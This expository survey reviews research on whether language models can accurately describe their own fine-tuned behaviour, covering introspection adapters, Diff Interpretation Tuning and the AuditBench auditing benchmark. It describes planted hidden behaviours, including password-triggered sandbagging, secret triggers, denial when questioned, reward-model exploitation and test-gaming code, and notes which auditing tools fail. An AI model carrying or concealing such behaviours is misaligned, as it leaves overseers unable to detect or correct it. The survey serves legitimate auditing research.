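In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on examples of a behaviour without naming it in the data. One model, trained to prefer gambles to safer options, could often say afterwards that it was risk-seeking. The researchers call this ability behavioural self-awareness. The term refers to accurate self-description and implies nothing about consciousness.

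Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, repeated three of these experiments on open models. One model learned to take gambles and another to write code with security holes. A third learned to play Make Me Say, a game in which the model tries to get its partner to say a secret word without saying it. The table shows how often each model then described its behaviour correctly.

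| What the model learned | One of the questions afterwards | Large adapter | Tiny adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| To take gambles | Does it prefer risk or safety? | 100% | 100% |
| To write insecure code | Does it write secure or insecure code? | 82% | 85% |
| To make people say "ring" | Which of ten words does it want the user to say? | 72% | 66% |
| To make people say "spring" | The same, with "spring" in the list | 68% | 56% |

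Many of the questions offered only two answers, so guessing would often succeed. As a check, Bozoukov and colleagues applied what one model had learned about gambling to the questions about code, and vice versa. Only 10–22% of the descriptions were then correct.

The last column is the more surprising one. A LoRA adapter leaves a layer's weight matrix W as it is and adds a correction to the layer's output:

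h = Wx + (α/r) BAx

Here x is the input to the layer, α is a fixed scale, and r is the rank of the adapter, the number of columns in B and rows in A. At rank 1, B is a single column, so the adapter can only change the output along one direction. In a layer with 5,000 inputs and 5,000 outputs, W has 25 million numbers and a rank-1 adapter has 10,000. The tiny adapter in the table had rank 1 and changed a single layer, and the researchers report results for the layer that worked best.

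Even without the adapter, adding one fixed vector to the original model's activations made it describe itself as risk-seeking every time, and the results for the other behaviours were close to those in the table. This allows a modest explanation of behavioural self-awareness. If fine-tuning mainly pushes a model towards the idea of risk, the push could change both which bet the model takes and which word it uses about itself. The description would be accurate, but the model would not have examined anything to produce it. The vectors for gambling and for insecure code were almost unrelated, so the experiments provide no evidence of a general mechanism for self-description.

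A single push towards one idea can't explain self-reports with many separate parts. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, fine-tuned GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini to make choices on behalf of 100 characters. Macbeth, for example, was always choosing between two flats that differed in five attributes, such as floor area and ceiling height. The researchers drew a random weight ω_i between −100 and 100 for each attribute, and the character chose the option o with the higher total

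Σ ω_i o_i,

where o_i is the option's normalised value for attribute i. A large negative weight for floor area would mean that Macbeth strongly preferred small flats, which no reader could guess from common sense. The training data contained 50 choices for each character but none of the weights.

Plunkett and colleagues then used thousands of new choices to estimate the weights the models actually applied, and separately asked the models how heavily they were weighing each attribute. The correlation between the reported and actual weights was 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o mini. For the original models, which had not learned the preferences, it was close to zero. A correlation of 0.54 means the reports account for about 29% of the variation in the weights, so they are informative, but many individual reports are far off.

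Further training improved the reports. The researchers trained the models on the correct weights for half of the characters, and the correlations for the other half rose to 0.74 and 0.75. For new characters whose preferences had never been trained into the models, the correlations rose from 0.46 and 0.40 to about 0.7. This result is harder to interpret, because common sense about what Jean Valjean would want in a breakfast cereal could shape both the choices and the reports. Plunkett and colleagues do not claim that the models introspect. Fine-tuning on the choices may instead have given the models a disposition to state the right weights.

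### Privileged access

People often know things about their own thoughts that an observer could not know. Philosophers call this privileged access, and *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua et al., 2024) tests for something similar in language models. The paper says a model M1 introspects on a fact about itself if M1 reports the fact correctly and a stronger model M2, given M1's training data, does not.

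The researchers asked a model about answers it would give. For example, a model might continue the phrase "Near the summits of Mount" with "Fuji". When asked for the second character of that continuation, it had to reply "u" without writing the continuation first. The researchers trained Llama 3.1 70B on 30,000 such questions about its own behaviour, and trained GPT-4o on the same facts about Llama. On new tasks, Llama predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time, and GPT-4o predicted Llama's correctly 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o is the more capable model, so ability doesn't explain the difference. When the two swapped roles, GPT-4o predicted its own behaviour correctly 49.4% of the time, and Llama predicted GPT-4o's correctly 36.6% of the time.

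Binder and colleagues suspect that the models simulate themselves. A model's earlier layers could compute the answer it would give, and its later layers could work out a property of that answer. This would explain why the models failed when the answer was long. For example, they could not predict the name of the main character in a story they would write, because a model can't compose a whole story in one pass through the network. The models also had no advantage over other models in predicting whether they would abandon an answer when the user asked "Are you sure?" Llama predicted this about itself with 74.5% accuracy, while GPT-4o predicted it about Llama with 76.5%.

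Sycophancy is closer to what a developer wants to know about than the spelling of "Fuji" is, and later evidence on such behaviour is also negative. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, measured how often models misbehaved in nine sets of tests, including tests of sycophancy, lying under pressure and cheating. They asked for predictions of these rates and calculated how well the predicted rates correlated with the measured ones across situations, with 1 being a perfect correlation.

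| Source of the prediction | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| The model about itself, given a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model about itself, given the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model about capable AI agents in general, given the exact questions | 0.28 |
| Other models about themselves, given the exact questions | 0.35 |
| How other models actually behaved | 0.53 |

Asking a model about itself predicted its behavior no better than asking it about AI agents in general. Llama 3.3 70B, for instance, wrongly predicted that it would never give up a correct answer under pressure in any subject. The only consistent effect of the word "you" was to make the answers more flattering. Blandfort and Pawar found the same pattern in much larger models, which were better at predicting how AI assistants behave but no better at saying which tendencies were their own.

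The results are consistent if a model can use only what it can compute within a single pass. They are still discouraging for anyone who hopes to learn about a model's general tendencies by asking it. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) similarly calls the evidence for privileged access mixed, and cites a study in which models' judgements of grammar matched their own probabilities no better than they matched other models' probabilities.

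Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel argue in *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) that even privileged access would not be enough for introspection in a strong sense. A model that labels a film review as positive also uses its internal states, but nobody calls that introspection. They want evidence that the model represents its own states as states, for example by representing that an answer was a guess. Binder and colleagues' results don't show this, because a model can simulate its answer without representing anything about itself. Plunkett and colleagues' results don't show it either, because they could come from stored knowledge of the weights.

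Someone inspecting a fine-tuned model can use a much weaker standard than Binder and colleagues' test. A model's report that it seeks risk would fail that test, because anyone who read the examples of gambling could conclude that they would make a model risk-seeking. The report would still be useful to an inspector who has never seen the examples. The inspector only needs a report that would have been different if the model had learned something else.

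### Diff Interpretation Tuning

If untrained self-reports are unreliable, models could be trained to give better ones. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) cites evidence that a model needs less data to learn to explain itself than another model needs to learn to explain it. But when Blandfort and Pawar fine-tuned models on records of the models' own behaviour, the training improved some predictions and also changed the behaviour, so the fine-tuned models were partly describing their earlier versions.

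Goel and colleagues avoid this by putting the training into a separate adapter, which an inspector attaches to ask a question and then removes. They call the method Diff Interpretation Tuning (DIT). For the hidden topics described in the first section, it works as follows:

1. The researchers choose a topic, such as American professional basketball. GPT-4o mini answers 270 questions in the role of a keen fan who brings the topic into everything.
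2. They fine-tune a copy of the original model M to give these answers when a message starts with the secret code. On messages without the right code, the training penalises any departure from M's own answers.
3. They repeat this with thousands of topics, which gives models M₁, M₂ and so on, each with a known label.
4. They freeze all these models and train one shared adapter A. With A attached, each model should answer the question "What topic were you trained on?" with its own label.

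The adapter minimises

L(A) = −(1/n) Σ_i Σ_t log P(y_{i,t} | q_i, y_{i,<t}; M_i ⊕ A),

where n is the number of models, q_i is the question, y_{i,t} is the t-th token of the correct label, y_{i,<t} stands for the tokens before it, and M_i ⊕ A is model i with the adapter attached. If a one-token label has a probability of 0.5, it adds 0.69 to the sum, and at a probability of 0.9 it adds only 0.11. The question and the adapter are the same for every model, so a low loss is possible only if the answers vary with what each M_i has learned.

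Goel and colleagues trained the adapter on 4,660 models and tested it on 100 others with new topics. The scores below, on a scale from 1 to 5, are for Qwen3-4B, a model with four billion parameters.

| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Ask the model what topic it was trained on | 1.21 |
| Ask 20 ordinary questions and have another model guess the topic | 1.38 |
| Ask the 20 questions with the secret code | 4.73 |
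| Attach the DIT adapter and ask for the topic | 4.76 |

The adapter did about as well as an inspector who already knew the code, but only after training on many models. An adapter trained on four models scored 1.19, one trained on 72 scored 3.24, and one trained on 1,165 scored 4.73. It also worked when the trigger was an invisible character instead of a code, scoring 4.66. Results varied more when the researchers taught the topic by changing all of a model's weights instead of using a small adapter. The scores were then 4.58 for Gemma 3 4B but only 2.75 for Qwen3-4B.

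In a second test, the answer was a whole sentence. Each model learned 100 invented news stories that all expanded on one headline, such as a report of a dragon boat race at a summer celebration in Vancouver. The headline itself never appeared in the stories. After training on 8,760 such models, a new adapter had to state the headlines of 100 others. It scored 4.22 for Qwen3-4B, compared with 3.65 for a simpler method in which the model wrote a story and another model summarised it.

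The adapter's mistakes in this test read like real news, so a reader without the true headlines would have no reason to doubt them. One headline was about a successful campaign to remove armed officers from schools, but the adapter's version was about a successful campaign to remove school uniforms. In another, officials had moved money from library renovation to road repairs, but the adapter reported a delay to the road repairs.

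The adapters also failed outside the task they had learned. The topic adapter scored 1.25 on headlines, and the headline adapter scored 1.22 on topics, both close to the minimum. Goel and colleagues then trained adapters for five models to report the secret code instead of the topic. These adapters were wrong in all 100 test cases for each model.

They suggest that the code that triggers a hidden behaviour may be harder to recover than the behaviour's topic. To name the topic, the adapter may only need to set off a version of the behaviour, which makes the model start producing words about basketball. To name the code, it would have to work backwards from the model's code detector to the code itself. If this is right, the adapter would be better at describing what a model does than when it does it.

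### Introspection adapters

An inspector usually doesn't know in advance whether to ask about a topic, a headline or something else. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) therefore extended the method to larger models and a much wider range of behaviours, training 682 models in eight categories.

| Category | Models | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quirks | 100 | Mentions tidal pools whatever the subject |
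| Rare quirks | 100 | Occasionally adds a made-up time of day |
| Triggered behaviours | 100 | Introduces errors, but only when correcting spelling |
| Simple rules | 98 | Always picks the cheapest home |
| Harmful roles | 100 | Plays down fire risks |
| Harmless roles | 100 | Acts as a medical expert who puts safety first |
| Harmful behaviour among harmless quirks | 56 | Encourages unhealthy emotional dependence |
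| Sandbagging (deliberately doing badly) | 28 | Answers mathematics questions correctly only if given a password |

The researchers mixed ordinary conversations into some of the training sets to keep the adapter from relying on the clear traces that narrow fine-tuning leaves. They also removed sentences in which a model stated its own rule and added examples with false triggers and normal answers.

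Training had two stages. In the first, the adapter learned to produce the right description for each model, with the same kind of loss as in DIT. The researchers varied the questions, including one about unusual characteristics that appear only with certain types of prompt. The second stage was meant to reduce invented reports. The researchers attached the adapter to models not used in the first stage and collected its descriptions, and an LLM judge scored each one from 1 to 10. They then paired a good description, y⁺, which scored at least 7, with a worse one, y⁻, which scored at least 2 points lower. In other pairs, y⁺ was the true description and y⁻ described an unrelated behaviour.

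They trained the adapter on these pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO), a standard method that learns from preferences without a separate reward model. For each pair it minimises

−log σ( β [ ln(p(y⁺)/p₀(y⁺)) − ln(p(y⁻)/p₀(y⁻)) ] ),

where p is the probability of a description under the adapter in training, p₀ is its probability at the end of the first stage, σ is the same function as in the forecasting formula earlier, and β is a constant. The loss falls when the good description gains probability relative to the bad one. The first stage only shows the adapter correct answers. The second also penalises specific wrong answers that it tends to give, and it improved the results on both familiar and unfamiliar kinds of model.

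The main test was AuditBench, a set of 56 models that have hidden behaviours and deny them when asked. An auditing agent could chat with each model and use one additional tool, and then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. With an introspection adapter for Llama 3.3 70B, at least one guess was right in 59% of investigations. The next-best tool reached 53%, and an activation oracle, the best tool that works on the model's internals, reached 44%. The adapter had learned from only six of the eight categories, and AuditBench's models came from different training methods. The adapter also often detected covert fine-tuning meant to make a model comply with harmful requests.

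For 50 of the 56 models, the adapter produced a correct description at least once across a set of direct questions. This measure is generous, because an inspector would also have to pick out the correct description from the false ones. Allowing the agent ten guesses is generous for the same reason, since nine can be wrong without penalty. The grading was also lenient: under its instructions, "I have issues with response length" counted as a match for a model that gives very long answers, although it would be equally true of a model whose answers are too short.

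Larger models gave better reports when they had an adapter. The researchers trained separate adapters for three sizes of Qwen3 and tested them on new behaviours from familiar categories. The share of answers with a correct description rose from 37.7% for the model with 0.6 billion parameters to 77.3% for the one with 14 billion. Without an adapter, the share stayed below 10% at every size.

### The model that exploits reward models

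Shenoy and colleagues also tried the adapter on a copy of the model organism that does whatever it believes reward models prefer. Over 100 questions, the adapter brought out 16 of the 52 supposed biases, compared with two for the model without the adapter. One of the 16 was a bias that the organism had read about but never practised. This is a good result, given that the adapter had learned to report one behaviour per model.

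But no answer included the aim that connects the biases, which was to get high scores from reward models. An inspector would have learned about some odd habits, such as putting chocolate in recipes, but would still have had to work out the aim. Auditors who used a natural language autoencoder did sometimes find it.

The adapter's training may explain part of the failure. A few of its training labels mentioned a purpose, such as playing down fire risks to cause harm, but none connected dozens of separate habits. Shenoy and colleagues suggest that the aim is less salient than the habits.

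### Invented behaviours

The main objection to introspection adapters is that they report behaviours the model does not have. Shenoy and colleagues acknowledge a high rate of false reports, in which the adapter attributes behaviours from its own training to models that never learned them. One common false report is that the model discourages people from seeking emergency medical care. The problem is worst when they attach the adapter to the base model. It has no implanted behaviour to report, and many of the adapter's reports about it are false.

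The training encourages this. Although the second stage penalised wrong descriptions, both stages used only models with an implanted behaviour, so no training example had "nothing unusual happened" as the right answer. An inspector who attaches such an adapter to a harmless model should therefore expect it to report an implanted behaviour anyway.

Shenoy and colleagues reply that the second stage already suppresses some inventions, and they also propose better preference training, calibrated confidence and the option to abstain. They use a second language model to group about 100 reports and keep the ones that recur, which removes random errors but not inventions that appear in many reports. In another experiment, they added yes-or-no questions about specific behaviours to the training, and the adapter then judged more than 90% of such claims correctly. An inspector could use open questions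 to identify suspected behaviours and yes-or-no questions to check them, but both sets of answers would come from the same network and might share its errors.

Some reports about a base model are true. The researchers took two models from AuditBench, each with a hidden behaviour that no direct question had brought out, and treated each as a base model. For each one, they trained a new adapter on fine-tuned versions of the model, without ever asking it to describe the hidden behaviour. When they attached the adapter to the base model itself, it described the hidden behaviour in 8% of answers for one model and 10% for the other. When they instead added the same behaviours after training the adapter, the rates were 22% and 26%. The adapter can therefore detect behaviour that was already in the base model, but it does so too rarely for the true reports to stand out from the invented ones.

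An experiment on sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on tests, shows how much the rate of false reports matters. The UK AI Security Institute had built two sandbagging models that ten earlier methods had failed to identify reliably. With an adapter attached, 33.0% of these models' answers reported some form of sandbagging, compared with 15.8% for comparable models that did not sandbag. By Bayes' rule, one such report multiplies the odds that a model is sandbagging by 33.0 / 15.8, or about 2.1. An inspector who initially put the chance at 10% should raise it to about 19% after a single report.

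More answers from the same model would help less than this suggests, because whatever prompts one false claim may prompt the others. Shenoy and colleagues add that the two models might resemble the researchers' own sandbagging models in some irrelevant way, such as style. The researchers also had no harmless model to compare the two with.

### What very small adapters suggest

Shenoy and colleagues argue that their adapter brings out knowledge already in the model rather than teaching it to introspect. Their main evidence is that tiny adapters also work. On Qwen3-14B, a rank-1 adapter in a single layer achieved 68.9% of the performance of a full adapter across all layers. Adding one fixed vector in one layer produced 2.38 times as many correct descriptions as using no adapter.

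The fixed vector is stronger evidence than the adapter that models can report what they have learned. A large adapter could store hundreds of ready-made descriptions, and a model's internal state would then only have to select one. A single vector can't store them, and it is the same for every model. It can push a model towards talking about its habits, but the content of a correct description has to come from the model.

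The researchers also looked at where this content appears in a model that adds a safety warning, with a list of protective gear, to every sentence. They used the logit lens, which shows the tokens that a middle layer would predict if it were the last. Words about safety gear were already present in the middle layers without an adapter, but they faded before the end of the network. With a rank-1 adapter attached, they lasted through to the output. Adapters placed beyond the middle of the network worked less well, perhaps because too few layers remained for them to take effect.

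This is evidence that the model contains the information, but it could do so in two ways. The model might represent the fact that it has a habit of adding warnings. Or the question might trigger the habit, as any other question would, and the adapter might turn the resulting words into a sentence that starts with "I". Goel and colleagues explain the topics and codes in the second way. A model that mentions tidal pools whatever the subject will also tend to mention them when asked about itself.

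The second way would be enough for an inspector who only wants to find the habit. It would work less well for a behaviour that has no characteristic words, such as giving worse answers to certain people. It would also have trouble with conditions. The word "refund" might surface easily in the railway's chatbot, but "only when the passenger is angry" would require information about when the habit operates. Shenoy and colleagues' adapter might handle conditions better than Goel and colleagues' did, because some of its labels include them and anger is a more meaningful trigger than three random digits.

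### Reading the model or repeating familiar categories

A correct report could still depend heavily on the adapter's training. The clearest sign is the effect of training on more categories of behaviour. The researchers trained adapters for Qwen3-14B on one to seven categories. On new behaviours from the training categories, the rate of correct descriptions rose from 20.5% with one category to 64.4% with seven. On AuditBench, it rose from 1.9% to only 10.0% with five categories and then stopped improving. Additional categories therefore helped mostly with behaviours like those the adapter had already seen.

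Changing an adapter's training data also changed its reports about the same models. When the researchers included the 100 models with harmless roles in the training data, the average rate of correct reports about harmful AuditBench models fell from 40.5% to 25.6%. They think the adapter had learned to expect harmless behaviour.

The sandbagging test is an example of the two influences combining. The adapter was trained on models that answer badly unless the user supplies a password. When attached to the Institute's two models, it typically produced reports that the model would get questions on current events wrong without a password. Both the subject and the password were wrong. Something in these models made such reports more frequent, but the details came from the adapter's training.

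Inspectors therefore have reason to trust the general kind of behaviour in a report more than its details, and to trust a report more when it doesn't resemble the adapter's training examples. If an adapter trained on spelling errors and tidal pools reports that a model favours a particular country's interests, the adapter's training is unlikely to be the source. A report of sandbagging from an adapter trained on sandbagging models could come from that training, so it needs to be checked against another model. The railway can do this easily because it still has the chatbot as it was before fine-tuning. It could attach the same adapter to both versions, ask the same questions many times, and set aside every report that was equally common in the two. This would remove the adapter's usual false reports, along with any true reports of behaviour that the railway's training did not introduce.

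## Testing whether a description is faithful

Comparing the reports from its two chatbots would let the railway discard the adapter's usual inventions, but the remaining reports could still be false. To test a report such as "It flatters passengers," the railway could have a reader use it to predict new replies. It could also tell the old chatbot to flatter passengers and see whether it then behaves like the new one. If a report names a cause, researchers can change that cause and see whether the behaviour changes. Researchers who plant a behaviour in a model can also compare a description with what they planted.

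| Test | What goes in | What the score measures | What a good score does not show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction | The description, new inputs and a reader | How much better the reader predicts the model | That the description names the cause |
| Known answer | The description and a planted behaviour | Whether the two match | That the method works on behaviour nobody planted |
| Re-enactment | The description and the base model | How close the instructed base model comes to the fine-tuned one | That the fine-tuned model works the same way |
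| Intervention | A supposed cause and a way to change it | How much the behaviour changes | How training produced the cause |

### Predicting new behaviour

An early version of the prediction test dealt with single neurons, the small units that make up a network's layers. As OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* describes, GPT-4 wrote a sentence about each of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2, an early language model. To score a sentence, a language model used it to guess how strongly the neuron would respond to each token of a text. The score was the correlation between the guesses â and the real activations a:

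score = corr(â, a)

Just over 1,000 neurons, about one in 300, had sentences that scored at least 0.8. Most sentences scored poorly.

A description can score well even if it is too broad. EleutherAI, a research group, gives the example of a feature that responds to "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". Suppose that "stop" occurs ten times in a text of 1,000 tokens, five of them after one of those words. The description "It responds to 'stop'" predicts five responses that don't happen, yet it scores 0.7. OpenAI adds that its descriptions cover only the texts a neuron responds to, not what the neuron does. A neuron that responds to full stops might help the network count sentences or predict a capital letter.

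*Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) applied the idea to whole answers. GPT-4 answered that a bacon sandwich would be hard to find in Casablanca, because Morocco is a Muslim-majority country where people seldom eat pork. A reader would expect the same answer about pork belly, but GPT-4 answered that pork belly was not hard to find. The explanation was sensible and factually correct, but it misled the reader about how GPT-4 would answer a similar question.

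They measure this with two numbers. Let C be the set of related questions for which the explanation implies some answer, h(x) the answer a reader infers for question x, and o(x) the model's real answer:

precision = (1/|C|) Σ 1[h(x) = o(x)]

generality = 1 − (average similarity between two questions in C)

"Humans do not eat meat" is a more general explanation than "Muslims do not eat pork" because it has implications for many more questions about food. On yes-or-no questions of fact, GPT-4's explanations had a precision of 81–84%. When the researchers made a model justify the answer it had not chosen, precision fell from 83% to 38%, so the measure detects bad explanations.

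People's ratings of how plausible an explanation was barely correlated with its precision (0.01), although the raters agreed with one another moderately well (0.39). The Diplomacy developers' ratings were a similarly poor guide to which hypotheses would help a reader.

A precision of 80% sounds good, but a reader might have predicted 80% of the answers without the explanation. Mayne and colleagues therefore have readers predict each answer twice, with and without it. If A is the share of correct predictions,

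uplift = A_with − A_without

normalised uplift = (A_with − A_without) / (1 − A_without).

A description that raises a reader's accuracy from 80% to 86% has an uplift of 6 points and a normalised uplift of 0.3, because it corrects 30% of the reader's mistakes. The readers were five language models, and the questions included whether a patient had heart disease and whether an employee would soon resign. For the 18 models tested, explanations raised accuracy by 4 to 11 points and corrected 11–37% of the mistakes. These are averages over helpful and harmful explanations, and between 5% and 15% of the explanations led all five readers to the wrong answer.

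The result also depends on the choice of new questions. If they differ from the original in only one detail, they don't test whether the description covers combinations of details. If they differ too much, the reader needs knowledge of the model beyond the description. Mayne and colleagues used real records that differed from the original in at most two features. If the railway tested only messages about late trains, the description "It offers refunds for late trains" could score well even though it leaves out the coffee.

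### Descriptions that fit any model

"It tries to help but sometimes makes mistakes" could help a reader predict the new chatbot's replies, but it would work just as well for the old one. To detect this, the railway could have readers apply the same description to both chatbots:

specific uplift = (uplift on the new chatbot) − (uplift on the old chatbot)

A sentence scores about zero if it is true of both. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* uses a related control for natural language autoencoders. The paper rescales the reconstruction score so that zero is the average similarity between a reconstruction and an activation from a different text. A description general enough to fit any activation would therefore score close to zero.

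Blandfort and Pawar ran such controls on models' predictions about themselves. Each model's answers matched other models' behaviour almost as well as its own, with an average difference in correlation of only 0.02. The researchers also gave models a record of their own past behaviour and asked them to predict their behaviour in new situations. These predictions had a correlation of 0.19 with what the models did, but predictions from a different model that read the same record had a correlation of 0.28. Most of Blandfort and Pawar's positive results failed at least one control.

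A low score can also mean that there was little to find. Blandfort and Pawar estimate how much of a model's behaviour is its own with

own share = 1 − (r/c)²,

where r is the correlation between the model's behaviour and the average behaviour of other models. The ceiling c is the correlation that a perfect predictor would reach given the noise in the measurements. If r is 0.8 and c is 0.9, about 21% of the predictable variation belongs to this model alone. The share was about 4% for which school subjects a model finds difficult and up to 97% for whether it follows a company's policies while carrying out tasks. A failure to describe what is distinctive about a model therefore means little in the first case and much more in the second.

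Mayne and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion about self-knowledge. In their tests, a model's explanation of its own answer helped readers more than an explanation by another model that had given the same answer, even when the other model was stronger. They asked about a single decision the model had just made, while Blandfort and Pawar asked how often a model would do something. A description of what training changed is closer to the second kind of claim.

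### What an average leaves out

The following example uses invented numbers. The railway sends the same 1,000 messages to its old and new chatbots, and 200 of the replies differ. In 150 of them the new chatbot flatters the passenger, in 30 it hedges, and in 20 it tells the passenger that it is safe to walk across the tracks.

A reader who has only the summary "It flatters" marks 160 replies as changed. In 150 cases this is right, and the other ten replies were merely polite, as before. The summary's scores are

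precision = 150/160 = 94%

coverage = 150/200 = 75%.

Coverage counts every changed reply equally. If the railway gives flattery and hedging a weight of 1 and advice to cross the tracks a weight of 100, then

coverage weighted by harm = 150 / (150 + 30 + 20 × 100) = 7%.

The table compares this summary with two longer ones, assuming that the extra words cause no new mistakes. The last column shows the share of the 1,000 replies that a reader sorts correctly into changed and unchanged. A reader who labeled every reply unchanged would score 80%.

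| Summary | Precision | Coverage | Coverage weighted by harm | Replies sorted correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "It flatters" | 94% | 75% | 7% | 94% |
| "It flatters and hedges" | 95% | 90% | 8% | 97% |
| "It flatters and sometimes says it is safe to cross the tracks" | 94% | 85% | 99% | 96% |

The second summary is at least as good as the third by every measure except the one weighted by harm, and a method that selected summaries by average accuracy would leave out the tracks. The weight of 100 is a matter of judgement, but any weight above 1.5 puts the third summary ahead of the second.

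The railway can calculate these figures only if it knows about the 20 replies. If it tested 50 random messages, it would have a 36% chance of seeing none of those replies. Kempf and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit to their frequency and accuracy scores, which apply only to differences that a method has already found. The railway could spend a few minutes reading the 50 changed replies that "It flatters" doesn't explain.

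### AuditBench

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models and used them to compare auditing tools. Shenoy and colleagues tested their introspection adapter on the same models. Each is a version of Llama 3.3 70B trained to play PRISM-4, an invented assistant with one of 14 hidden behaviours. These include always flattering the user, subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, making up citations about AI safety, and giving Anthropic's researchers nothing but praise.

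They planted each behaviour in two ways, using either conversations that demonstrate it or documents that describe it. They then trained the models not to reveal the behaviour, using either a weaker or a stronger method, which gave four models for each behaviour.

The investigator, an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, makes its ten guesses after writing 25,000 tokens. It succeeds if another language model judges that at least one guess captures the hidden behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues ran 16 investigations for each combination of model and tool, or 896 for each tool.

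They compared chat alone with chat plus one of twelve tools. Three of the tools prompt the model in unusual ways. Prefilling makes it start its reply with chosen words, user sampling makes it write the user's next message, and text completion makes it continue plain text outside a chat. Three more tools automate these methods: a second model writes up to 100 varied prompts, and the agent receives all the results. Another tool provides transcripts from Petri, a program that tests models in invented scenarios. The remaining five use the model's internals: sparse autoencoders (SAEs), activation oracles, the logit lens and two kinds of steering.

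| What the agent had besides chat | Success |
|---|---|
| Automated text completion | 58.0% |
| Automated user sampling | 53.2% |
| Automated prefilling | 51.6% |
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| The three tools without automation | 34.5–35.0% |
| Petri transcripts | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The introspection adapter's 59% came from a separate study, so it can't be ranked against the 58% here.

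These averages hide large differences between the models. Automated text completion succeeded more than 80% of the time on models trained on documents. Those models had learned about PRISM-4 from plain text, so asking them to continue plain text may produce text close to their training data. The automated tools helped much less on models trained on conversations. In the hardest group, trained on conversations and then given the stronger training against confession, nine of the twelve tools did worse than chat alone, and none beat it by more than about 2 points. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* reports the same divide for a later method, which beat earlier results on the document-trained models but hardly helped with the others.

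Tools that use the model's internals had mixed results. They raised the average success rate from 40% to 47% in the easiest group, the document-trained models with the weaker training against confession, but lowered it by almost 4 points with the stronger training. For some behaviours, the tools made a large difference. One set of models argues against regulating AI, but only when the conversation turns to specific laws. In the easiest group, the agent found this in one of 16 investigations by chatting, in eight with an SAE and in 14 with an activation oracle. The SAE's labels included AI governance, which led the agent to ask about it.

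### When a good tool does not help

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested the tools without the agent. They gave a tool's output to a language model and asked for ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, or asked whether single outputs pointed clearly to it. Some tools that did well in these tests did not help the agent. The researchers call this the tool-to-agent gap.

One reason is that the agent often didn't use its tools. It never used plain text completion in two thirds of the investigations that offered it. The automated version of that tool reliably brought out several behaviours in document-trained models, but an agent with the plain version found those behaviours only about 15% of the time.

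Other tools distracted the agent. A model steered towards honesty often confessed to faults it did not have, which the agent then investigated. Agents that read the Petri summaries asked the model about a third as many questions of their own. They became better at finding models that defer to users who are wrong (41 of 64 investigations, up from 17), but worse at finding models that withhold information to protect animals (37, down from 60).

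The agent did not always guess correctly, even when it had relevant evidence. One model writes code that returns the expected test results without solving the problem. The SAE found features for the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. For another model, the Petri summaries described growing enthusiasm over the course of a conversation, but the agent reported sycophancy.

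A known-answer score therefore measures both the evidence and the investigator reading it. A better investigator could raise every tool's score without any change to the tools.

The answer key can also be incomplete. Some of the first AuditBench models wrote the user's next message after finishing their own, because about 11% of certain training examples had, by mistake, a user's message in place of the assistant's reply. In the worst affected model, this fault appeared in 66% of answers to a set of test prompts. An agent that reported it would have correctly described an effect of training but received no credit, because the key listed only the intended behaviour. The researchers corrected the data, retrained the models and reran the experiments.

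### Language models as judges

AuditBench uses a language model to decide whether a guess is right. In many studies a language model also writes the descriptions, and if the writer and the judge make the same mistakes, the score won't reveal them. In Kempf and colleagues' pipeline, for example, Gemini 2.5 Flash does both. If it mistook bluntness for rudeness, it would describe the blunter model as ruder and then confirm its own description. Testing on new prompts would not expose the error, because Gemini would make the same mistake when judging the new responses.

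Using judges from several developers reduces this risk. Mayne and colleagues' five readers came from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. But models learn from much of the same text, and developers often train them on one another's answers, so they probably all share some mistakes.

Researchers can also compare a judge's answers with people's. Chen and colleagues asked GPT-4 and human readers what an explanation implied. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, GPT-4 agreed with people about questions of fact nearly as much as people agreed with one another (0.49 and 0.50). On a second task, inferring which of two replies a model would prefer, agreement was 0.30 between GPT-4 and people and 0.27 among people. Matching people on this task is weaker evidence that the judge is reliable, because people agreed so little with one another.

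If a program can count a behaviour, checking its description doesn't require a judge. In Kempf and colleagues' results, the hypothesis about tables applied to 11.4% of new prompts according to the judge, close to the direct count of tables in the newer Gemini release. A program can't count flattery this way, so the most important descriptions are often the hardest to check without a judge.

A judge might also accept a guess that is too vague, such as "It has unusual opinions about politics" for a model that favours Russia, though that guess would fit many other models. When Sheshadri and colleagues had a language model grade single tool outputs, they told it to reject terms that could describe many behaviours. Another safeguard would be to give the judge the descriptions of all 14 behaviours and ask which one the guess fits best.

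### Re-enacting the description

If a description of training is complete, a base model that follows it as an instruction should behave like the fine-tuned model. Let M be the base model, M′ the fine-tuned model and M + d the base model with the description d in its prompt. If D measures how much two models' replies differ, a simple score is

R = 1 − D(M + d, M′) / D(M, M′).

R is 1 if the instructed model matches the fine-tuned one and 0 if the instruction brings it no closer. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the railway's old chatbot offers refunds to 5% of angry passengers and the new one to 85%. If the old chatbot offers them to 65% when given the instruction "You offer refunds to angry passengers", the difference shrinks from 80 percentage points to 20, so R is 0.75. The railway would also have to check how the instructed chatbot responds to polite passengers, because the instruction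 might make it offer refunds to everyone.

*Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024) describes a test of this kind for preference data. A language model writes principles that might explain why people preferred some answers to others, such as a preference for shorter answers, and another step removes near-duplicates. A language model then receives only the principles and chooses between the same pairs of answers. The score is the percentage of its choices that match the original ones. This measures how well the principles summarise the data, not what a model trained on the data would learn. The score also needs a comparison with choices made without principles, since a language model's choices would match people's fairly often anyway.

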